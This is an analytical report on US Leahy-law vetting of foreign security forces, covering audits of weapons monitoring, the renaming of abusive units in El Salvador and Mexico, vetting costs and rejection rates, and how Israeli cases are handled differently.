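The United States does have one process for examining what recipients do with its weapons. GAO recommended in June 2022 that the State Department develop guidance for investigating whether Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates had used American weapons improperly in Yemen. In response, the department created the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance, which it began to use in August 2023. Officials first assess whether an incident more likely than not harmed civilians and involved American weapons held by an authorized recipient. If so, they consider whether it broke any law or agreement, and then draw up an action plan.

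The department had expected to finish each case in about two months. Between August 2023 and December 2024 it received 617 reports, mostly about the war in Gaza, and did not complete an investigation of any report it had found credible. By April 4, 2025, the total had reached 634. Officials had closed 54 of these because they thought it unlikely that civilians had been harmed or that American weapons were involved. Nine had moved past the first stage, and 571 were still in it, including 473 for which nobody had begun the analysis.

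Officials blamed the scale of the war, the difficulty of getting information from a battlefield and a lack of staff. A single source had submitted 472 incidents at once. The department estimated that each case took about 100 hours, and in December 2024 it had the equivalent of five full-time staff working on them. At that rate, the 571 cases at the first stage would take more than five years.

The process accepts reports only from American government employees, through an internal email address. The monitoring group Airwars had counted more than 8,000 incidents of civilian harm in Gaza by February 2025, but neither it nor the United Nations could submit reports directly. GAO recommended that the department find a way to accept outside allegations. The department replied that this was unnecessary because it already had a process for considering information from human rights groups and the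 press, and that a public reporting system would be impractical with its current staff.

The second reason is stronger than the first. American employees may forward a news story or a human rights group's report, but officials acknowledged that it was nobody's job to look for such material. The department already runs a public portal for allegations under the Leahy laws, so it can accept reports from outsiders. But hundreds of cases were already waiting, and thousands more would probably have made the queue longer without speeding up any investigation. GAO also recommended a staffing strategy. The department did not explicitly accept or reject either recommendation, but it said it would identify the staff and resources it needed.

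The Biden administration also tried to control how other governments used US weapons, through its arms sales policy and by asking them for written promises to respect the laws of war. The State Department judged 66 of the 67 promises it received credible and was still reviewing the last when President Trump rescinded the requirement in February 2025. The department paused no arms transfers because of either measure.

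### Suspected breaches and missed inspections

American officials learn of some violations of arms transfer terms, usually through Defense Department staff stationed abroad. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (September 2025) examined what the State Department did about them. Auditors interviewed officials at ten diplomatic posts. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations, such as a government failing to secure weapons or passing them to someone else.

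The State Department had never clearly told defense staff which incidents to report, so they used their own judgment. Its investigations were also inconsistent. Officials looked into one possible violation by gathering information, reviewing the transfer agreements and working with staff in the country to resolve it, but did nothing about another. The law requires the department to tell Congress about substantial violations that may have occurred and any unauthorized transfer that did occur. It had reported three incidents since 2019. For most of the others, it couldn't show that anyone had decided whether to report them.

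GAO made six recommendations, including clear instructions for defense staff and a procedure for deciding what to tell Congress, and the department agreed to all of them. The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress* notes that GAO can't compel a department to follow its recommendations. The article also quotes John Lindsay-Poland of Stop US Arms to Mexico, who noted that most American arms exports are commercial sales, which this audit did not cover.

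Even the narrower job of tracking weapons can break down in wartime. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (December 2025) examined the tracking of the most sensitive weapons sent to Israel. Officials are supposed to check these weapons' serial numbers and storage every year. Dayton Daily News reported that in November 2024 they were up to date on these checks for only 44 percent of the items available for inspection. Defense News (2025) put the value of the poorly tracked aid at more than $13 billion. The auditors attributed the gaps to staff shortages and wartime conditions.

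The auditors' main worry was that adversaries could obtain the weapons and learn how they worked. Better checks would reduce that risk, and more staff can improve the checks. The Intercept describes marked improvement in Ukraine after the Defense Department expanded its monitoring there. But a complete inventory of the weapons in Israel would not have shown what Israeli units had done with them.

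### Did abusive units pass?

Some of these weaknesses are more likely than others to let an abusive unit through. An out-of-date course may do little harm if experienced colleagues teach new staff the current rules. Missing information is more serious, because a unit that nobody identifies will pass regardless of its record, as the memos for the Gulf and Egypt allowed. Weak follow-up also affects later decisions. If officials never investigate the Honduran shootings, they may have nothing on file when the same police unit next applies for training.

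The department fixed the problems in roughly the reverse order. It updated the course and issued guidance within a year of the 2013 audit, but it did not require screening of equipment recipients until 2017, and the backlog of civilian harm cases was still growing in 2025. One innocent explanation is that a new course costs much less than a team of investigators. Still, a list of implemented recommendations can make the system look better than it is.

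To check whether abusive units had passed vetting, auditors could take a random sample of approved units and search for reports of abuse in sources the vetting staff had not used, such as court files and the records of local human rights groups. Someone outside the department would then decide whether the reports met the standard of credible information. When the Fellowship of Reconciliation tried something similar in Colombia, American officials disputed the links it drew between units and abuses. Auditors with access to INVEST and classified files could establish such links more reliably. They might still be unable to publish their results, since the department kept secret even the share of Egyptian trainees it had failed to vet.

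## How do abusive units keep receiving aid under a new name?

Officials file a unit's record of abuse under the unit's name. If a government renames the unit, or dissolves it and moves its members to a new one, an official who looks up the new name may find nothing. Relabeling is any such change that separates a unit from its record, even unintentionally. Journalists have documented it most fully in El Salvador, where officers from a police force blamed for dozens of killings joined a new unit that the United States also supported.

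### El Salvador's FES and the Jaguars

El Salvador set up the Special Reaction Forces, or FES, in April 2016 to fight the street gangs MS-13 and Barrio 18. The force had 600 soldiers and 400 police officers, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2018), which Agnès Callamard wrote after visiting the country. Its members worked in squads of four to ten under police command.

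In August 2017 the Salvadoran magazine Revista Factum published a three-month investigation of one squad, which it blamed for three killings, the sexual assault of two teenage girls and an extortion. Officers had shot one man in a house and then reported a gunfight over the radio. Another victim was shot once in the forehead and seven times through the back, according to the autopsy. A civilian who had accompanied the squad had described the crimes to prosecutors in May. The police detectives who interviewed him instead asked where gang members were and about his contacts with reporters.

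CNN's *US-funded police linked to illegal executions in El Salvador* (2018) extended the accusation from one squad to the whole force. It reported that the FES had killed 43 alleged gang members in the first six months of 2017 and that Salvadoran police had investigated several of those deaths as murders. Nobody has established how many of the 43 were murdered. ThinkProgress' *US-backed special forces accused of human rights abuses in El Salvador* calls all 43 killings illegal and credits the figure to the UN, but CNN presented it as its own finding. A deputy police commissioner, Karla Andrade, denied that the police executed anyone.

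Two anonymous sources who knew the American aid program told CNN that it had helped the FES. One described the equipment, which is also listed in an American report to Congress that doesn't name the recipient. Public documents seldom identified the units that benefited from American aid to El Salvador, which totaled $67.9 million in 2016 and $72.7 million in 2017.

The American embassy told CNN that the US government took such allegations "extremely seriously" and had consistently raised concerns about abuses by the security forces, in a reply quoted in El Salvador Perspectives' *US funding elite units implicated in executions* (2018). According to ThinkProgress, the embassy also admitted that the United States had assisted the FES. Neither statement explains how the FES became eligible for aid. Several people told InSight Crime, a news outlet that covers organized crime in Latin America,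 that they had raised killings by Salvadoran forces with State Department officials as early as 2016. They said the officials had brushed off the claims and blamed the gangs.

By the time CNN published its investigation in May 2018, the police had merged the FES with the Special Police Operations Unit to form the Specialized Police Tactical Unit, known as the Jaguars. They dissolved a third unit, the Police Reaction Group (GRP), in the same reorganization. The UN report attributes the reorganization to the disappearance of an officer, Carla Ayala. She disappeared from the GRP's premises in December 2017. La Prensa Gráfica's *Inicia vista pública contra acusados de asesinato de agente Carla Ayala* (2020) reports that the man accused of shooting her, who was still a fugitive when the trial opened, had belonged to the GRP. ThinkProgress also says the police disbanded the FES partly because of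 an officer's alleged kidnapping, but it wrongly attributes the kidnapping to FES members.

The police chief, Howard Cotto, said that none of the GRP's more than 200 men and 16 women would join the Jaguars, InSight Crime reported. He did not exclude FES officers, although Factum had published its findings about six months earlier. CNN found that many FES officers had joined the Jaguars, and that many of them had never been investigated for the alleged abuses. The Jaguars' commander told CNN that the United States helped train the unit and supplied equipment other than weapons. El Salvador bought the guns itself from an American manufacturer, and officials interpret the Leahy laws as not covering such purchases.

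No public evidence shows that the police reorganized to get around American law. The scandal that prompted the change concerned the GRP, and no source reports that the United States had barred the FES. InSight Crime called the replacement of one elite unit by another cosmetic, but its complaint was about impunity in El Salvador. According to ThinkProgress, Callamard described a wider pattern in which units accused of abuses reappeared under new names with the same personnel. Whatever the motive, an embassy officer who searched for the Jaguars in the spring of 2018 would have been looking up a unit only a few months old.

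### A renamed unit in Mexico

The link between old and new units is much clearer in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas, because the commander stayed the same. The state police had a heavily armed special force with the unlikely name of the Center for Analysis, Information and Studies, or CAIET. In 2019, according to the news agency AP, prosecutors charged that its officers had pulled eight people from their homes in Nuevo Laredo, dressed them as cartel gunmen and shot them. The Intercept's *DEA and ICE Award Mexican Police Commander* (2021) reports that human rights advocates found evidence against 40 members of the unit but that prosecutors charged only two. In August 2020 the state renamed the unit the Special Operations Group, or GOPES. (The Salvadoran police unit that merged into the Jaguars used the same initials, but the two have no connection.)

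In January 2021, attackers shot 19 people, at least 14 of them Guatemalan migrants, near the town of Camargo and burned the bodies. A judge ordered 12 of the 150 officers in GOPES, a Tamaulipas state police unit, held for trial. In its *Recomendación No. 168VG/2024*, issued in September 2024, Mexico's National Human Rights Commission (CNDH) attributed the deaths to the state police.

The new name does not seem to have fooled American diplomats. AP reported that the United States used both sets of initials for the force and tried to distance itself from it. But three of the 12 accused officers had taken State Department courses in 2016 and 2017, before they joined the special unit, and the embassy said their training had fully complied with Leahy vetting. If they had no record at the time, the vetting was correct, but it could not have shown where the state would assign them later.

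American law enforcement agencies kept working with the unit. In 2019 the Phoenix office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had warned staff that the commander's officers in the old unit were detaining people who in most cases then went missing. In August 2021 the DEA and an investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement honored the successor unit, giving the same commander plaques at the American consulate in Matamoros. A DEA official told The Intercept that the agency was recognizing the unit's help with investigations and arrests, and that the commander had no outstanding warrants. Prosecutors had not charged him over the Camargo killings. The Leahy laws probably did not apply to the plaques, which were neither training nor equipment.

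### Four routes around a check

There are four ways that aid can reach an abusive unit after vetting, and each gets past a different stage. Relabeling in the strict sense is only one of them.

A records search can miss a renamed unit because INVEST entries, human rights reports and newspaper stories all use the old name. An official in Washington who searches for the new name finds nothing against the unit. Embassy staff are better placed to notice the change, because it may have been in the local news. But they move on, and McNerney and colleagues found that frequent turnover among American officials already caused confusion at several steps of vetting. Once the people who remember the old unit have left, their successors can connect the two names only if someone wrote the change down.

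Vetting a unit misses abusers who transfer into it. Suppose a sergeant who tortured prisoners moves to a traffic police station that has a clean record because it has never harmed anyone. Vetting the sergeant individually could reveal the torture, but only if somebody has named him as responsible. He may not be vetted individually at all if the whole station applies for a course together.

Offenders' names are especially hard to find in El Salvador's court records. Under a 2013 reform, courts must protect an accused officer's identity from arrest until the final judgment, so a search of the records could miss an officer already on trial. Few cases reach a judgment. By the end of 2017, judges had permanently dismissed the cases against 189 of the 238 police officers whom prosecutors had charged, according to the UN Human Rights Council report. Witnesses in several areas also said that a new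 team replaced the army officers involved in a killing immediately afterward, so some soldiers may not even be linked to the place where it happened.

A government can defeat vetting by nominating a clean unit in place of the real user. A defense ministry could put forward an engineering company with a spotless history, then send men from a barred commando unit to the course. The vetting could be thorough and accurate but cover the wrong people. American officials depend heavily on the host government to identify whose records to check. The Defense Department told VICE World News (2021) that it does not select which foreign units it trains. Embassy staff complained to McNerney and colleagues that they could get little information about how partner forces were organized, and some had begun to research this themselves. Neither the Salvadoran nor the Mexican reporting describes a substitution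 of this kind. Proving one would take a witness who saw who attended, or records of who received the equipment.

A government can get around vetting by moving equipment between units after delivery. Officials can vet the battalion that signs for a shipment of radios, but a general can move the radios to another battalion the following week. After delivery, the safeguards are the recipient's promises and whatever custody monitoring the Americans do. For non-traceable assistance, the recipient promises only to keep aid from units named on an American list. If the government dissolves a barred unit and the Americans don't list its successor, the government can equip the successor and still claim to have kept its word. Access to software would be even easier to pass on, since an officer can share a password without any equipment going missing.

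A government can also combine these routes by renaming a barred unit and transferring its most notorious officers elsewhere. This makes both the unit and the officers harder to trace, even if the government did it for ordinary administrative reasons.

### What the rule on transferred offenders settles

Under State Department guidance, moving offenders to another unit does not count as bringing them to justice. A torturer who moves to another station still has a badge, a gun and prisoners, and no court has heard the case. A former director of the State Department office that runs Leahy vetting described a stricter standard in a Just Security article about the Israeli battalion Netzah Yehuda. In seven and a half years in the job, the former director had never seen purely administrative measures, such as discharges and reprimands, accepted as sufficient; the standard was prison for those directly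 responsible.

If the United States had barred the FES, this rule would have kept the ban in place after its officers moved to the Jaguars. But the ban would have made no practical difference, because nobody requests training for a unit that no longer exists. The request would come from the Jaguars, and officials would have to decide whether the Jaguars were a new unit or the FES under another name. The rule on transfers would not help them decide, because it determines when a ban ends, not which units it covers.

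Neither statute mentions successor units. The State Department's law withholds aid from a unit when there is credible information that "such unit has committed" a gross violation, and the Jaguars did not exist at the time of the 2017 killing. An official who reads the law literally would therefore approve them. One who considers its purpose would object that any government could then escape a ban by renaming the unit by decree. Both readings are reasonable, but the second is closer to what Congress was trying to achieve.

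As Congress first passed it, the Defense Department's law barred training for a unit if there was credible information that a member had committed a gross violation, so the arrival of a single known offender could arguably have barred a new unit. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress deleted the reference to a "member" in 2000. To bar training, officials now need credible information that the unit itself committed the violation. The change protects a battalion from losing its training because of one recruit's past, but it also means that an offender's record does not automatically count against his new unit.

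### When is a new unit the old one?

Suppose the United States has barred a police unit of 200 officers from aid because of torture. The government dissolves it and announces a new unit of 200, of whom 120 came from the old one. An American official who searches for the new name finds nothing. A second official asks for both rosters, compares names and dates of birth, and finds the 120 officers who served in the barred unit.

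That figure looks decisive, but it depends on how the government distributes the 120 officers. Here are three possibilities:

| What the government does with the 120 officers | Share of each receiving unit that came from the barred unit | Share of the barred unit still in service |
|---|---|---|
| Puts them all in one new unit of 200 | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Spreads them evenly over three new units of 200 | 20 percent | 60 percent |
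| Adds them to an existing force, making 800 in all | 15 percent | 60 percent |

The same people remain in service in each case. If officials treated a new unit as the old one only when more than half its members came from it, the government could pass the test by placing those officers in units where they made up no more than half the members. If officials instead considered how much of the barred unit was still in service, they would catch all three arrangements, but in the last one they would also withhold aid from 680 people who had never served in it.

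A low overlap is also weak evidence that the offenders have gone. Suppose ten of the original 200 officers carried out the torture and nobody knows which ten. If the government picked the 120 at random, the chance that it left out all ten would be less than one in 10,000. Even if it picked only 20 at random, the chance of including at least one torturer would be about two in three. Real transfers are not random, since a careful government would leave out the suspects, while a careless one might keep the most experienced interrogators. So the percentage matters less than who chose the officers and how they were chosen.

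Overlap in members is better evidence about the unit's habits. If Rickard is right that units pass habits on, 120 people who have worked together for years will probably bring theirs along, especially under their old commander. Officials therefore have a reason to count some members more heavily than others, since the presence of a commander who approved the torture is stronger evidence about the new unit than the presence of 30 drivers and clerks.

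Officials can also compare the two units' duties, territory, bases and equipment, and check how soon one replaced the other. In Tamaulipas, nearly all of these tests suggest that GOPES succeeded CAIET. GOPES had the same commander, served in the same state police and did similar work, and AP described it as created from CAIET's remains. In El Salvador, the results are mixed. The Jaguars had the GRP's objectives and, according to InSight Crime, very similar features, but took their officers from the other two units. They therefore succeeded the GRP in function but partly succeeded the FES in membership. Without a roster, nobody outside the government can say what share of the officers came from the FES.

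The main practical obstacle is obtaining the rosters. The host government holds them and could leave names off to hide the connection. It may also have a good reason to keep them secret. Official Salvadoran figures show 60 killings of security personnel in 2017, up from 13 in 2013, and a leaked list of elite police officers could get some of them killed. INVEST is a partial substitute because it stores the names and units of people embassies have already vetted, but it would include few members of a unit that had never sought American training.

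### Where to set the threshold

No percentage of shared members separates a new unit from an old one in every case, so officials would do better to use the overlap to decide how closely to look. If any known member of a barred unit turns up in a new one, they could check that person. If a tenth of the new unit came from the barred unit, they could check everyone who transferred and ask the government how it chose them. If more than half did, or if the commander stayed the same, they could presume that the ban carries over until the government shows otherwise. Both the unit of 200 in the example and GOPES would face that presumption.

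A threshold of a tenth may be too low for a small police force. Officers there move between a handful of units throughout their careers, so officials could spend most of their time on innocent transfers. A higher threshold would save work, but a government that knew the figure could stay just below it. Counting a barred unit's former members across all successor units together, rather than one unit at a time, would make this harder.

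A presumption would also be unfair to some people. If all ten torturers in the example were among the 120, a ban on the new unit would still fall on 190 officers who had tortured nobody, 80 of whom had never served in the old unit. Officials interviewed by McNerney and colleagues already worried that questionable allegations could taint whole organizations when only a few people were responsible. A strict rule could also discourage governments from dissolving abusive units, which is sometimes the right thing to do, because every unit that took in a former member would then lose its aid.

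A government can restore aid by acting against the culprits, as Rickard argued, but only if it knows who they are. The State Department's law no longer requires officials to tell the government why they withheld aid. Officials who treat a new unit as the old one should at least say which allegations they are relying on, so that the government could keep the accused officers out, investigate them, and ask for a new decision on everyone else.

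Name searches can also be unfair to units that keep their names. Suppose a barred unit replaces a quarter of its members every year. After five years, fewer than a quarter of the original members remain, but the unit is still barred. A successor with 60 percent of another barred unit's members can pass because its name is new. If officials accept that a new unit can count as the old one because they share members, they also have some reason to give weight to a complete change of members. Such a change should not lift a ban by itself, but it would strengthen a government's case if the government had also prosecuted the unit's offenders.

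The Salvadoran police screened officers by unit membership, but they applied this test to the wrong unit, or at least to only one of the two that needed it. They kept more than 200 GRP officers out of the Jaguars after a colleague allegedly killed a policewoman, although most of them probably had no part in her death. But they admitted officers from the FES, which had killed 43 people in six months by CNN's count, without first finding out which of them had committed murder.

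## What does vetting cost, and how much does it stop?

Checking one police officer or one battalion costs the State Department little, and formal rejections are rare. In fiscal year 2024, officials completed 227,571 cases and rejected 96 over gross violations of human rights, or about one in 2,400. NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting* takes these figures from the department's annual report to Congress. Each case is one individual or one unit, so a course for 30 officers from the same station can produce 31 cases, one for each officer and one for the station.

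### Caseload and money

Officials vetted nearly 165,000 individuals and units in fiscal year 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the caseload has grown by more than a third since then. Some vetting staff said that the 2011 rule on checking a trainee's unit had added to their work. Some embassies also vet people they don't have to. McNerney and colleagues found four that vetted participants in every activity, whoever paid for it. One of them did so even when the host country bought American training with its own money, so an embassy can evidently vet self-funded buyers without Congress requiring it.

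The table combines their figures from INVEST with figures for 2024. The rejections include those for reasons other than human rights, which accounted for 186 of the 282 in the last row.

| Period | Cases | Approved | Rejected | Cases per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 641,156 | 91 percent | 2,079 | 308 |
| 2015 | 182,969 | 90 percent | 284 | 644 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 227,571 | 98 percent | 282 | 807 |

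(A footnote in the RAND study gives the first two rejection rates as 3.24 and 1.55 percent, which is ten times too high.)

Approvals rose mainly because cancellations fell, from about 16,000 in 2015 to 2,783 in fiscal year 2024. Better paperwork may explain the drop, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm it.

Congress's dedicated funding for vetting has grown much faster than the caseload. In the early 2010s it was about $2 million a year, which paid for several vetting positions in the regional bureaus and a few contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Rights Issues* (2017) lists $5 million for fiscal year 2015 and $7 million for 2016. For 2024, Congress directed $20 million to vetting, or about $88 a case, compared with roughly $12 in fiscal year 2012.

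The $20 million works out to about $13,500 for each case stopped on human rights grounds, counting 96 rejections and 1,383 suspensions. Suspensions count because a suspended nominee gets no aid either. Dividing by rejections alone gives about $208,000 each, which exaggerates the cost of stopping a suspected abuser.

The $88 excludes the time of embassy staff, who do much of the work, because embassies typically pay for vetting from their own administrative budgets. The embassy in Mexico City, the second busiest, reportedly used money from the Mérida Initiative, an American aid program against drug trafficking. If embassy staff spent an average of one hour on each case, the 2024 caseload would take about 110 people working full time. The real average could be far from an hour, because a recruit with a clean record takes much less work than a colonel whom several newspapers have accused of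 torture.

### Who does the checking

GAO counted 15 people doing the vetting in Washington in 2013. If they had checked every case from fiscal year 2012 twice, once for each of the two bureaus, each person would have done about 88 checks a day, spending five and a half minutes on each. The actual load was lighter because embassies finish the vetting for Fast Track countries themselves. Searches that find nothing are also quick, leaving more time for the hard cases. But a staff that size could not have investigated thousands of accusations a year, and in 2018 the State Department OIG found that it wasn't doing so.

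The embassy in Bogotá handled 30,000 to 35,000 individuals and about 1,400 units a year, roughly a fifth of the worldwide total, with two full-time vetting staff. It attributed this to low staff turnover, and it had also built its own databases and required requests well in advance. Only two of the 18 embassies that McNerney and colleagues asked about staffing had anyone working solely on vetting. At one of the other 16, the official in charge stopped responding to vetting matters during a congressional visit.

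None of those embassies called its staffing inadequate, but the Congressional Research Service had heard complaints from small embassies and from some of the busiest. The difference may be partly because the RAND study excluded countries that received less than $1 million in military and police aid, which made small embassies with few cases less likely to be included.

In 2025 the State Department closed most offices of the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, which oversees Leahy vetting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026), the department also abolished the post of the under secretary responsible for human rights and shifted responsibility toward its regional bureaus. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the reorganization would remove redundant offices. The bureau kept its assistant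 secretary, a post the law requires. In February 2026, Congress asked for a report on how the changes had affected vetting.

They could affect vetting in two ways. First, vetting needs someone in the human rights bureau with the time and standing to object to a nominee, because the regional bureaus also have to keep good relations with the governments whose forces are under review. Second, the department also closed the bureau's geographic offices, whose staff followed particular regions. It had previously encouraged American human rights groups to send reports of abuse to the bureau's country officers.

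Vetting staff may also have less published information to work with. Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025) describes the State Department's annual human rights reports as a source that policymakers could use to apply the Leahy law. The edition published in August 2025 dropped subjects such as privacy, fair trials and peaceful assembly. Those omissions matter less for Leahy vetting than for checking an agency for abusive surveillance. For the next edition, staff were reportedly told not to cite groups that promote policies contrary to the administration's executive orders. That could affect Leahy vetting more, because human rights groups often identify the unit responsible for an abuse.

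### What RAND found

The Defense Department asked RAND how to apply its own Leahy law better. Of the 156 countries that received American military or police aid in 2014, the researchers chose 20, including some with a reputation for effective vetting and some with human rights concerns. They interviewed staff at 17 embassies and obtained summary totals from INVEST, but not the underlying records.

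INVEST couldn't separate cases under the Defense Department's law from those under the State Department's, so a study commissioned to improve one of the laws had to use figures for both. The researchers were asked to study only the vetting process and did not examine how well the laws improve the conduct of foreign forces.

The Western Hemisphere had the most cases every year and the most rejections, but the share of its cases that were not approved stayed fairly low and steady. In South and Central Asia, suspensions rose as a share of cases. Cancellations rose sharply in every region from 2014 on.

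Embassy staff said a decision could take from two to 42 days. Delays often began when the host government sent incomplete names, ranks or birth dates. Others began at the embassy, when staff had more urgent work or had to research an accusation, or in Washington during busy seasons. Late requests added to the pressure. In 2015, about 10 percent of submissions from the Western Hemisphere and more than 45 percent of those from Africa arrived late.

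Washington usually processed late requests in time by moving them to the front of the queue, which penalized embassies that had planned ahead. Several embassy staff said submitting early did not bring an earlier decision. One embassy discouraged lateness by requiring its second-ranking diplomat to approve any late request.

The study's main recommendation was that the two departments create four joint working groups, covering the process, disputed cases, training and staffing, and relations with partner governments. It also proposed five extra days to review any case heading for suspension or cancellation, fuller notes in INVEST on how officials reached each decision, and a human rights coordinator at every regional military command. Embassies with approval rates below about 95 percent would get their own groups to resolve problems.

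Most of these changes would give the Defense Department, which paid for the study, more influence. That is defensible, because its officials often know a partner's forces well and could correct a mistaken identification. The 95 percent threshold is harder to defend. A low approval rate can mean that an embassy handles its paperwork badly, or that its staff have found that the country's forces torture people. Because a low rate would bring extra meetings, staff would have a reason to avoid submitting difficult cases.

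### Complaints about lost training

Some American officers complain that vetting prevents training they need and damages relations with partner forces. Officials at one embassy told McNerney and colleagues that they had canceled 25 training events because participants had been suspended or rejected. Elsewhere, officials suspended a "golden boy" of the local military over an accusation that the embassy couldn't explain to his superiors. One unit lost all its training over press allegations that an interviewee considered false. In 2015, Nigeria's president accused the law of "aiding and abetting" the insurgent group Boko Haram, according to Vice News.

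The researchers could not find evidence that vetting caused an excessive number of cancellations. At least two heads of American regional commands had asked for such evidence and received little. Many interviewees said that when a candidate failed, the embassy usually sent someone else. One official kept a list of people who had already passed and could take a place at short notice.

This is a fair reply to the claim that vetting blocks training on a large scale, but it doesn't settle the matter. INVEST doesn't record which events went ahead, so the researchers had to rely largely on interviews. A replacement may also be less suitable than the first choice. And some training is lost before anyone could cancel it, so vetting totals don't include it. U.S. Africa Command reported that partners had stopped putting some candidates forward because they were frustrated with the process, or because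 a weak allegation would take too long to disprove.

Interviewees said that telling a partner government about the evidence could ease tensions and lead to more serious talks about human rights. In Mexico, American officials met their counterparts every two weeks to discuss vetting cases.

Critics also warn that governments may turn to other countries for weapons and training. The Congressional Research Service treated this as an open question in 2014, and the RAND study did not measure it.

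### Why so few rejections

A rejection rate of one in 2,400 could mean that almost everyone who seeks American aid has a clean record, or that officials miss most of the abusers. Rejecting 96 abusers in a year would stop nearly all of them if 100 applied, but fewer than one in ten if 1,000 applied. The published total would be the same in both cases.

As in Egypt, embassies and host governments screen out some likely failures before the official count begins, which U.S. Africa Command called "self-screening". If a general knows that a battalion will fail, he can nominate another. Vetting then keeps aid from the abusive battalion without recording a rejection, so a low rejection rate is partly what we should expect if the ban works. Other checks on preselected groups also reject very few people. According to GAO, the Defense Department denied nine of more than 29,000 cases in its security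 checks on foreign military students between October 2019 and March 2023.

In fiscal year 2024, officials suspended more than 14 cases on human rights grounds for every one they rejected. Together, suspensions and rejections made up about one case in 154. This combined figure is a better measure of how much aid vetting withholds than the rejection rate alone, though a suspension is not a finding of guilt and some suspended nominees will have done nothing wrong.

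Vetting also misses abuses that officials never learn about. The Fellowship of Reconciliation later conceded that the vetting staff for Colombia did not have the information human rights groups had collected about soldiers' murders of civilians. The staff may have searched their files properly and still approved the wrong units.

McNerney and colleagues thought vetting was "relatively effective" at identifying abusers and found little evidence that approved units went on to commit abuses. Their evidence came mostly from interviews and statements by human rights groups, which praised vetting more often than they reported failures. Neither department tracked whether the people or units vetted in roughly 824,000 cases from 2011 to 2015 were later accused of abuse. The researchers recommended that embassies check the names in new accusations against past approvals and record any matches. This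 would reveal only mistakes that led to an accusation naming the person or unit.

Even a small error rate would matter at this volume. If one in 500 approvals in fiscal year 2024 was wrong, about 445 abusive people or units passed vetting, more than four times the number rejected on human rights grounds. An audit of 1,500 randomly chosen approvals could detect an error rate of that size. Auditors with good enough sources would expect to find three mistakes, with only about a 5 percent chance of finding none.

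### A public list of 113 units

The State Department's public lists named 113 ineligible units in May 2025, but former officials told Keith and Uppal that thousands of units were ineligible. Even if there were only 2,000, the lists named fewer than 6 percent of them.

The department published its first list of barred units in 2017, six years after Congress required it to name them. The law sets no deadline, and the list for 2022 came out in December 2023. By May 2025, the department had not published a list for 2023 or 2024.

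Former officials pointed to suspensions as the cause of the gap, which the department does not have to report even to Congress in confidence. They didn't think overuse of the national security exception was the cause, and late publication cannot account for a gap this large. Barred units from the four countries that receive non-traceable assistance can also stay off the public list, but there were only 23 of them as of February 2025. The Defense Department publishes no names. Former officials may also be counting units that would fail vetting but that nobody has nominated, which would explain some of the gap.

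For anyone outside the government, the list is therefore a poor guide to which units are safe to supply. An AI company could correctly reject a customer that appeared among the 113 names, but it would learn almost nothing from a name's absence. Keith and Uppal want Congress to require a fixed publication date, yearly totals from both departments, and the reasons for each ban. Publishing the reasons would also help the unit's own government know what it had to investigate.

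### Do bans change how forces behave?

The evidence that bans make foreign forces less abusive is mostly testimony from officials. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service noted that nobody had systematically studied the results of the Leahy laws. Besides the Colombian testimony, the main example comes from Mexico. Rebecca Chavez, then a senior Defense Department official, argued that vetting had contributed to a fall of more than 50 percent in abuse reports there over three years. That figure alone can't show whether vetting contributed, because Mexican authorities may have had other reasons to restrain their forces, and victims may have reported less.

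Simply comparing a unit's abuses before and after a ban would also be misleading. Officials tend to bar a unit after an unusually bad period, so its abuses might fall the next year even without a ban. A better study would compare barred units over several years with units in the same country that faced similar accusations but had not sought American aid. It would need the names of the barred units and the dates of the bans, most of which are not public.

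A ban can influence a government only if the government knows about it, wants the aid and believes that prosecuting the offenders will restore the aid. The State Department reports that embassies tell governments about rejections over gross violations and urge them to act, though the statute no longer requires it. But rejections are a small minority of the cases stopped on human rights grounds, and governments may never learn the reasons for the rest. A government that sees few barred units regain aid has little reason to think that prosecuting offenders will restore it.

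Sending substitutes may weaken the incentive further. When an embassy replaces a rejected officer with a colleague, the American program goes ahead, which addresses the complaint about lost training. But the host government also gets nearly everything it asked for and can leave the rejected officer in his job.

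## Does vetting hold when the recipient is a valued partner?

American officials have barred units in several countries whose cooperation they want, including Ukraine, Jordan, Egypt and Turkey, a NATO ally. As of late 2025 they had not barred any Israeli units, although the State Department had concluded in 2024 that five had committed gross violations of human rights. In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration, while negotiating for Cameroon to take in deportees, had agreed to equip a Cameroonian unit accused of torturing prisoners to death. Vetting can hold when the recipient is a valued partner, but its record is much worse where senior officials have made the decision themselves.

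### Four countries with a vetting forum

When officials can't know in advance which unit will use American aid, as in Egypt, Israel, Jordan and Ukraine, a Leahy vetting forum reviews accusations against the country's forces as they come in. Officers from these countries still go through the ordinary checks when they apply for a course.

According to GAO, the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, which oversees arms sales and manages military grants, led the creation of the forums for Israel and Egypt and sits on all four. The human rights bureau also takes part, and the Defense Department and the American embassy in the country may join. So the officials who oversee arms sales to a partner also help decide which of its units are too abusive to receive weapons.

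Members of a forum review the reports of alleged abuse and what the government has done to investigate and punish those responsible. They also determine whether American aid or weapons were involved and consider whether the unit qualifies for remediation. The department then either sends the government a list of barred units or makes a recommendation to the Secretary of State.

Determining whether a unit used American weapons can take a long time, and the law does not require it. A soldier can torture a prisoner without any American equipment. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2025), 11 senators reminded Secretary of State Marco Rubio that a unit becomes ineligible if it commits a gross violation, whatever equipment it used.

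By February 2025 the forums had barred 11 units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel. The difference in procedure is better evidence of unequal treatment than these totals, because the countries' forces differ in size and conduct, and a forum that received more accusations would probably bar more units.

### How Israel's procedure differs

In ordinary vetting, junior and mid-level staff decide nearly every case. Charles Blaha, who directed the State Department's vetting office, said his office oversaw about 200,000 cases a year and that he never saw one go above his level, Truthout reported in 2024. Israeli cases, by contrast, go to the Secretary of State.

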